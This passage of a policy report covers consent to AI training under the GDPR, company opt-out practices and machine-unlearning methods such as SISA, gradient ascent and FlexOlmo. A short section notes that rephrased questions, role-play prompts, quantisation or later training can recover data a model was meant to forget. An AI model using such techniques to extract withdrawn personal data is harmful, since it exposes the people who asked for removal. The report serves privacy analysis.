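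His objection should work better on the next model, unless Meta builds that model by training the old one further or using its outputs. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) mentions a partial remedy from France's data protection regulator, the CNIL. It advises developers who still hold their training data to retrain periodically so that erasure requests take effect, as long as the burden is not disproportionate. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt this is realistic, because retraining is expensive and uses a lot of energy.

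Clara has the weakest protection. She can object only if she knows the photo exists, and under the Cologne court's reasoning, the ban on using information about her illness begins only when she asks. Meta's measures to disguise names and phone numbers would help, but leave faces visible. Meta could reduce the problem by excluding posts that appear to discuss another person's health from training, without waiting for a request.

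### A proposal to write AI training into the GDPR

The European Commission has proposed a new GDPR article, 88c, confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Member states opposed it in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Their common position, agreed on 21 October and announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), nevertheless includes a version of the article.

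The Council's text is not law, so for now Meta and its users have the same rights and duties as in 2025. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported in early October that the Parliament's political groups were still far apart.

noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the article a "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail over people's. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, more neutrally reads it as confirming a legal basis that companies already use, and one that would still require them to weigh their interests against people's. Cornelißen's reading better fits the article's reference to legitimate interests, because that basis includes the weighing. But noyb has identified a real risk,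 since a regulator might find it harder to decide against a company once the law names AI training as a permitted purpose.

The right to object could also end up weaker than the Commission intended. EAIF's (2026) position paper on the original proposal describes a right that companies could not override. According to noyb, the Council's version refers only to the existing right in Article 21, which companies can override. If that wording survives, users would still depend on promises such as Meta's to honour every objection form. The Parliament could fix this by restoring the unconditional right.

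Sensitive data would get a separate rule. Cornelißen explains that companies could not deliberately collect such data for training, but some could remain in a dataset by accident. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This would help Clara more than the Cologne ruling does, because the company would have to act even without a request from her, though only if it noticed the caption.

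### What chatbot companies do with earlier chats

Chatbot conversations can be more private than public Facebook posts. Anthropic did not normally train on consumers' chats with Claude until it changed its terms in August 2025. Users of the free, Pro and Max plans then had to choose whether to allow it, and existing users had until 8 October to decide. The notice had the switch for allowing training already set to "on". The GDPR requires consent to be a clear affirmative act, so accepting the notice without changing the switch would be weak evidence of consent in Europe.

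Anthropic also said it would keep chats for up to five years if the user agreed to training, and for 30 days if the user refused. The change applied to new chats and to old ones that a user resumed. It did not apply to business customers.

Anthropic said that if users agreed to training and later changed their minds, it would stop using both their new and stored chats in future training, but the chats would remain in any training already under way and in finished models. Suppose a user agrees in October, Anthropic begins training a model in February, and she opts out in March. Her chats from before February can still shape that model, even if its release is months away, but they should not be used to train the next one.

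OpenAI has long used consumers' ChatGPT conversations for training unless they switch off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". In 2025 it promised not to train on new conversations after a user opted out. That is narrower than Anthropic's promise, which expressly covers stored chats as well. Even after opting out, if a user rated an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI could use the whole conversation for training. Users could delete old chats, which OpenAI said it would normally erase from its systems within 30 days.

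A court suspended that last assurance for several months. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves, because they might be evidence in the copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy promises. Its duty to save new chats ended on 26 September, but it still had to keep those it had already saved.

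The order was about preserving evidence and did not allow OpenAI to train on the deleted chats, but people who had deleted a conversation about their health or marriage could no longer be sure it was gone. The Everalbum order made a similar exception for material needed in lawsuits, and such exceptions are hard to avoid. Companies could reduce the harm by storing less, since a court or a hacker could obtain far more from a five-year archive than from a 30-day one.

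### Whether anyone can consent to training

An opt-in system at Meta and the chatbot companies would answer noyb's main complaint. Pistilli and Trevelin, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that even an opt-in system would not produce meaningful consent.

Their first argument is about scope. Consent should be informed and specific, but nobody can foresee what a generative model will produce. An actor might let a company train a speech system on her voice for audiobooks, and the same system could then make her appear to endorse a politician. Their second argument is about time. A person consents once, but the model goes on using what it learned, developers keep modifying it, and its outputs may become training data for other models. They call the third the "autonomy trap". A borrower who agrees to the use of her financial history may help to build the system that later refuses her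 credit.

The argument about scope seems too strong. People validly consent without foreseeing every consequence, as when patients give tissue samples for future research. They need to know the kind of use and its limits. The actor's agreement could be specific if the company promised to generate only audiobooks and a court would enforce the promise. The argument is much stronger against general-purpose chatbots, whose developers cannot state such limits because they sell the model for almost any use.

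The argument about time is the most convincing. Withdrawing consent rarely undoes the past, and Article 7(3) of the GDPR leaves earlier uses lawful, but a trained model continues to benefit its owner after the withdrawal. The autonomy trap also implies that refusing consent doesn't help much. If enough other borrowers agree, the lender can still build the system and use it on the person who refused.

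Pistilli and Trevelin cite a proposal by the legal scholar Custers that consent should expire. A company could ask people to renew it before each major model, with separate choices for, say, safety research and commercial training. This would suit systems that change, because someone who had let a company train a text model on her chats could refuse when it planned one that imitates voices. People would get more notices, however, and those who get too many tend to accept without reading. Letting consent expire by default would avoid that problem, since ignoring a notice would count as a refusal.

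Collective bodies could do the reading and bargaining for many people at once. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has negotiated agreements with voice companies that let actors opt in or out and give them some control over how their voices are used. Pistilli and Trevelin think it is unclear how much these agreements protect actors. Actors can also strike, an advantage Facebook users lack. A users' council without the power to refuse might fare like Amsterdam's Participation Council, whose objection to Smart Check did not stop the city.

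Another reply is to set limits that apply whatever people agree to. Pistilli and Trevelin want to move much of the burden from users to developers and regulators, through privacy-protecting defaults and stricter legal duties. They also discuss the philosopher Flick's suggestion of treating consent as a waiver of particular expectations. The law would first establish what people can expect, such as that nobody will train on their private messages, and people could then agree to waive a specific expectation.

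This last approach is the best starting point for training on Meta's scale because only it protects Clara, whom nobody asked for permission. It cannot replace individual choice, since people feel differently about companies using their own posts. It would be sensible for the law to exclude private messages and other people's health information from training, and for companies to ask before using the rest.

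## Removing a person's data from a trained model

Ben, the Facebook user who objected after Meta had trained its 2025 model, can ask Meta to erase his posts from its training files, but erasing them does not change the model. Training adjusts a model's parameters in steps. Suppose one of Ben's posts contributes to step 1,000 of a million. It shifts the parameters slightly, and every later step builds on that shift. Reversing the shift after training would not produce the model Meta would have had without the post, because the later steps would have been different too.

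Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, write that developers had no efficient way to measure what one record contributed to a large neural network. The surest way to remove a record's influence is to retrain the model from the start without it. Machine unlearning aims for the same result with less computation.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training twice on the same data can produce two different models, so Bourtoule and colleagues define exact unlearning by comparing probabilities. An exact method must produce the same distribution of models as retraining without the deleted data, meaning that each possible model is equally likely under both procedures. Suppose a lender retrained its model many times without one borrower's record, and 70% of the resulting models approved a certain applicant. If the lender instead removed that record with an exact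 unlearning method, again many times, about 70% of the resulting models would also approve the applicant.

Nobody can confirm exact unlearning just by inspecting the finished model. Models trained on different data can have the same parameters, and parameters can also vary between training runs on the same data, so the provider has to show how it produced the model.

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference from retraining. A common definition limits the difference with two numbers, ε and δ. It borrows them from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can affect a result. For anything a model might do, the following must hold:

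Chance after unlearning ≤ *e*^ε × chance after retraining + δ

ε limits the relative difference between the unlearned model's chance of producing a given output and a retrained model's chance, and δ allows a tiny extra amount. The limit applies in both directions. If ε is 0.1, δ is 0.00001 and a retrained model would have a 20% chance of revealing a certain phone number, the unlearned model may have a chance of at most about 22.1%. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

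Proving that a method meets such a limit is hard for large models. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports that most of the theory covers models with few parameters and training problems with a simple mathematical form, and that researchers still poorly understand how accurate most unlearning methods are and whether they can be certified.

### SISA: retraining one part of the model

Bourtoule and colleagues designed an exact method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The provider splits the training data at random into, say, 20 shards and trains a separate model on each. To get a prediction, it runs all 20 models and takes the most common answer. A person's record affects only one of the models. If she withdraws it, the provider retrains only that model, which takes about one-twentieth of the computation needed to retrain all 20.

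With slicing, the provider adds each shard's data to the training in stages and saves a copy of the model before each stage. When a person asks for their record to be removed, the provider can retrain from the last copy saved before that record was added. On average, this reduces the computation needed for a single request by up to another third.

The savings from sharding shrink as requests accumulate, because they fall in different shards. If a provider with *S* shards handles *K* requests together, it must expect to repeat about this share of the full training:

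Share retrained ≈ 1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*

If the training data is split into 20 shards, there is a 95% chance that a random deletion request doesn't affect a given shard, and a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of 10 such requests do. The provider must therefore retrain about 40% of the shards on average.

| Requests handled together | Shards to retrain, of 20 | Share of full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
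| 10 | 8 | 40% |
| 20 | 13 | 64% |
| 60 | 19 | 95% |

Handling 10 deletion requests one at a time would cost about 50% of full retraining, so waiting to handle them together saves money. But while it waits, the provider keeps using data that people have withdrawn.

Bourtoule and colleagues expected about one deletion request for every million records, based on how often people asked Google to remove search results. A dataset of 10 million records would then bring about 10 requests. A scandal or a notice like Meta's could bring far more, and SISA saves little retraining time once requests exceed three times the number of shards.

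The researchers tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It handled eight deletion requests on shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on photos of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder test with 1,000 categories of photo, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests. The share of photos whose correct category was among the top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points, because each shard's model had too few examples of each category.

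Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced this loss. In a similar test with 10 shards, top-five accuracy was less than one percentage point below a single model's. But SISA's guarantee then covers only the data added afterwards, so it doesn't help someone whose photo was used to train the starting model.

The one-twentieth figure also assumes that all of one person's data is in one shard. A Facebook user may have thousands of posts, and if Meta scattered them at random, nearly every shard would contain some. Meta would have to group posts by user before splitting the data. Even then, friends' posts about that user would be in other shards.

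Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest reducing retraining further by grouping people who are likely to withdraw in small shards. They warn that this may make the model less fair, because people for whom models work badly may be especially likely to withdraw. As those people left, there would be less and less data to train the models for their shards. A provider that grouped people this way should compare error rates between groups after each round of withdrawals.

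According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA's guarantee of exact deletion also requires that people's requests not depend on the models the provider has published. In practice, requests may depend on those models, for example if people ask for deletion because a model revealed something about them. The paper offers a modified version, with independently selected shards, that keeps a deletion guarantee in such cases.

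### Adjusting a finished language model

*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) notes that sharding works for any type of model, including decision trees. For a large language model, though, running 20 models instead of one would be expensive. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a provider also cannot add such a method to a model it has already trained. Most unlearning methods for language models therefore adjust the model after training.

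One of the simplest is gradient ascent. A language model normally learns by lowering its loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the next word in its training text:

Loss = −ln(probability of the correct next word)

Gradient ascent reverses training on the text to be forgotten, adjusting the model to raise its loss on that text. Suppose a model has memorised a customer's phone number and gives the correct last digit a probability of 90%, which is a loss of about 0.1. When gradient ascent has lowered the probability to 1%, the loss is about 4.6.

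The loss has no upper limit, so if the developer keeps raising it for too long, the model gets worse at other things, such as giving phone numbers that it should know. Developers therefore also train the model to keep its loss low on the data they want to retain. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that found this balance between forgetting and retaining crucial. Raising the loss too far can also make the digits of the person's phone number unusually improbable, which might reveal that the number was in the training data, because a model that had never encountered it would give each digit an ordinary probability.

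These methods need much less computation than retraining, but most offer no mathematical guarantee of forgetting. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists such guarantees among the field's unsolved problems.

### FlexOlmo: leaving out a separately trained module

A provider that keeps data sources separate from the start can avoid adjusting the model later. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model built from modules, called experts, that the model's operator can leave out without retraining. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute, led the work.

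Training begins with a public model of 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public web text. Each data owner, such as a newspaper, takes a copy and adds a new module, which starts as a duplicate of part of the public model. The owner trains the module on its own data and keeps the rest of the model frozen. Because every module learns to work with the same frozen model, the modules also work together without anyone pooling the data.

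A router selects which modules process each token, separately at each layer of the model. It stores an embedding for each module, a list of numbers that starts as a summary of the owner's documents and is refined by training. The router scores how well the token matches each embedding, activates the four best-matching modules out of eight and combines their outputs, giving more weight to better matches. To withdraw a newspaper's data, the operator deletes the newspaper's module and embedding, and the router selects from the remaining modules.

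Shi and colleagues tested this with seven modules, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts. The full model averaged 52.4 across the tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. On news writing, the full model scored 80.7 and the public model 76.0. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

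Keeping the data apart lowers performance even if nobody withdraws. In a smaller experiment with three modules, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a model trained on all the same data together scored 51.5 but used about twice as much computing power. When joint training used the same computing power as FlexOlmo and half the data, it scored 46.3. A loss of about four points could be acceptable to a hospital or publisher that would otherwise refuse to contribute.

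An optional training step may make removal incomplete. After combining the modules, developers can adjust all the embeddings together, using public text similar to the owners' data. If the operator later removes a module, the remaining embeddings may retain a slight influence from it. The operator could avoid this by repeating the step after each removal or by skipping it. Skipping it lowered the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

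The larger limitation is that FlexOlmo can remove only a data owner's whole contribution. If a single patient withdraws from a hospital's module, the hospital must either retrain the module or remove it and lose what it learned from the other patients. People whose writing is in the public web text cannot withdraw it this way.

Ai2 (2025) says data owners can decide when their data is active in the model, but this is true only while they, or someone they trust, control the software. Ai2 also reports that a Danish project built on FlexOlmo wants people to download only the modules they need and run them on their own hardware. This would be convenient, but a newspaper that withdrew its data would then depend on every user to delete their copy of its module.

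Modules that are easy to remove do not always keep training data separate. *EMO* (2026) describes a model that loses only about one percentage point of performance when three-quarters of its experts are removed. But its developers trained the experts together to save memory, so deleting some of them would not prove that a person's data was gone.

### How unlearning is tested

One way to test unlearning is to compare the resulting model with one that was never trained on the data. The TOFU benchmark does this with fictional writers. Researchers fine-tune a language model on questions and answers about the writers, apply a method to unlearn some of them, and compare the result with a model that was not trained on those writers. When a real person withdraws consent, the provider can make this comparison only by retraining the model without their data, an expense that unlearning is meant to avoid.

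Membership tests estimate whether a particular record was in the training data. A simple one checks whether the model gives the record a higher probability than similar text that was not in the training data. If the test does no better than guessing on withdrawn records, that is some evidence of removal, though a weak test would give the same result even if the records had not been removed.

Extraction tests check whether a model can be made to reproduce its training data. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from FlexOlmo's maths data and had the model continue each one 10 times from its first 32 tokens. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

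| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, which had not seen the maths data | 0.1% |
| FlexOlmo with the maths module | 0.7% |
| Separate model trained further on the maths data | 1.6% |

The 0.1% shows that a model can sometimes reproduce a text it never trained on. The researchers also tested their method on a model they had made to memorise a small dataset, and extracted 60% of the documents.

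### How forgotten content comes back

A model can pass the standard tests and still reveal what it was supposed to forget. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) finds that this can happen when someone rephrases a question or asks the model to play a role. Models that process images have similar problems. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, point out that existing tests often don't check whether forgetting extends to new examples. A model might no longer name a woman in the photos used for unlearning but still recognise her in others. The researchers retested several methods on new examples and found substantial gaps of this kind.

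Forgotten content can also return after a routine change to the model. Providers often compress models by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. In 2024, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* reported that one model kept 13% of its knowledge of some books after unlearning but recovered about 89% of it when quantised.

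*QUAIL* (2026) explains why compressing a model can undo unlearning. Unlearning often changes each parameter only slightly, and the rounding used in compression can cancel the change. Suppose the compressed format allows only values 0.125 apart, such as 0.25 and 0.375. If unlearning lowers a parameter from 0.30 to 0.28, both values round to 0.25. When this happens to most parameters, the compressed model is nearly the same as if the provider had never attempted unlearning.

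With newer methods, compressing the model no longer restores nearly everything, but it can still restore some of what a person asked the provider to remove. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its forgetting largely survived compression, although the strongest compression made the model somewhat less useful. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its own method on news articles and books. After compression, the score for reproducing forgotten news word for word rose from 1.1 to 5.8, which is still low, and the score for knowing what the articles had reported rose by almost half, from 19.4 to 28.8. Neither score rose for books.

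Further training can also restore removed content, even when the new data are unrelated to it. Bogen and colleagues cite a study in which a model that had unlearned information about biological hazards recovered it after training on harmless, unrelated text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax, the structure of sentences, as a cause. A company could therefore remove a person's data from a model when they withdraw consent, then restore it with a later update that nobody connected to the request.

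Testing the model alone may also miss data held elsewhere in the system. A chatbot may look up documents in a database or store notes about its users, and unlearning does not affect either. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey of the field, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that tests on models do not yet establish that data have been removed from these outside stores or will stay removed after later updates.

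Before releasing any update, including a compressed version, providers should therefore check that withdrawn data has not returned. They could keep a set of tests for this and withhold any version that fails, much as the FDA expects device makers to set pass marks before retraining. Retraining without the data avoids this problem, as long as nobody adds the data back.

### Removing data does not control what a model outputs

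Even perfect removal leaves some problems unsolved. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which eliminates training data's influence on a model's parameters, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. They argue that people often ask for one when they need the other.

Suppose Clara's friend posted a photo of her in hospital, and Meta removes it and retrains the model from the start. The chatbot can still suggest a diagnosis if somebody tells it Clara's age, her symptoms and the name of her medicine, because the model has learned from other people's posts what that medicine usually treats. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar case. They also describe an image generator that was trained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse but could still draw him, because its training data included people's own photos that showed the character.

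A provider can instead suppress answers that mention Clara's illness, but what the model learned from the photo remains in its parameters, and an unusual question may get around the block. The filter may also need to store her name and illness to recognise them, so the provider would have to keep the information she wanted deleted.

Bogen and colleagues concluded that unlearning alone cannot make a model meet every legal or policy aim, and they doubted that the technology would improve much soon. The compression results show some progress since then, but unlearning still fails on rephrased questions and new photos, which supports their caution.

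The same paper contains much of the case for using unlearning anyway. The law often has a narrower aim than making a model incapable of producing something. If a person objects that a company used her data without valid consent, removing the data may be enough, even if the model can still infer facts about her from data that other people agreed to share. If she objects that strangers can find out about her illness, suppression may matter more. The EU's top court took a similar approach in 2019, when it required Google to hide certain search results from people in the EU without necessarily deleting the underlying information.

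They also suggest that judges and regulators could require reasonable best efforts and look at the steps a developer took, instead of expecting perfect results. This is sensible, because otherwise a provider would have to promise results it can't deliver or do nothing. But a provider should say whether it has removed a person's data from the model or only blocked her name from appearing in answers, since she may have objected to its profiting from her data at all.

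### The records a provider needs

None of these methods works unless the provider can find the data. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) stresses that developers must first identify what a model should forget, and that the original training data of modern language models are often unavailable or only partly disclosed. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may therefore not be able to find a person's data in it. Even the original developer may struggle because, as Bogen and colleagues note, training data are rarely organised by person.

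The provider must also record how the model's versions are related, as the loan model from the beginning of this report shows. Suppose a borrower took out a loan at a city branch after version 1 launched and now withdraws her repayment record.

| Model | Did it learn from her record? | What exact removal requires |
|---|---|---|
| Versions 1 and 2 | No, since her loan came later | Nothing |
| Version 3 | Yes | Retrain without her record |
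| City copy | Yes, through version 3 and again in fine-tuning | Start from the new version 3 and fine-tune without her record |
| Rural copy | Yes, but only through version 3 | Start from the new version 3 and repeat the fine-tuning |

If the company checked only which training files contained her record, it would miss the rural copy, any later model trained on version 3's outputs, and any compressed copy it had sent to another bank.

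The provider needs to know whom each record concerns, where it came from, and what use the person agreed to and when. For each model, it needs a record of the training data, the earlier model it started from, and everyone who received a copy. A provider that uses SISA must also record which shard and slice contain each record, and keep the copies of the model saved during training. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) proposes preserving a trace of the training so that data can be deleted exactly from language models with billions of parameters. These records are hard to recreate when somebody withdraws consent.

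The records are themselves a privacy risk, because they show whose data trained which model. The provider could identify people by random codes and store the key separately, where only staff who handle withdrawals can access it. After deleting someone's data, the provider may need to keep just enough information to recognise and exclude the same data if a supplier sends it again.

Withdrawal of consent can also conflict with a duty to keep old versions for investigations, such as the one Canada imposes on federal departments. If the loan company keeps the original version 3 in case a rejected applicant sues, that copy still reflects the borrower's record. The company could take it out of use, restrict access to it and set a date for deleting it. It could then tell the borrower which versions no longer use her data, which archived copy still does, and when it will delete that copy.
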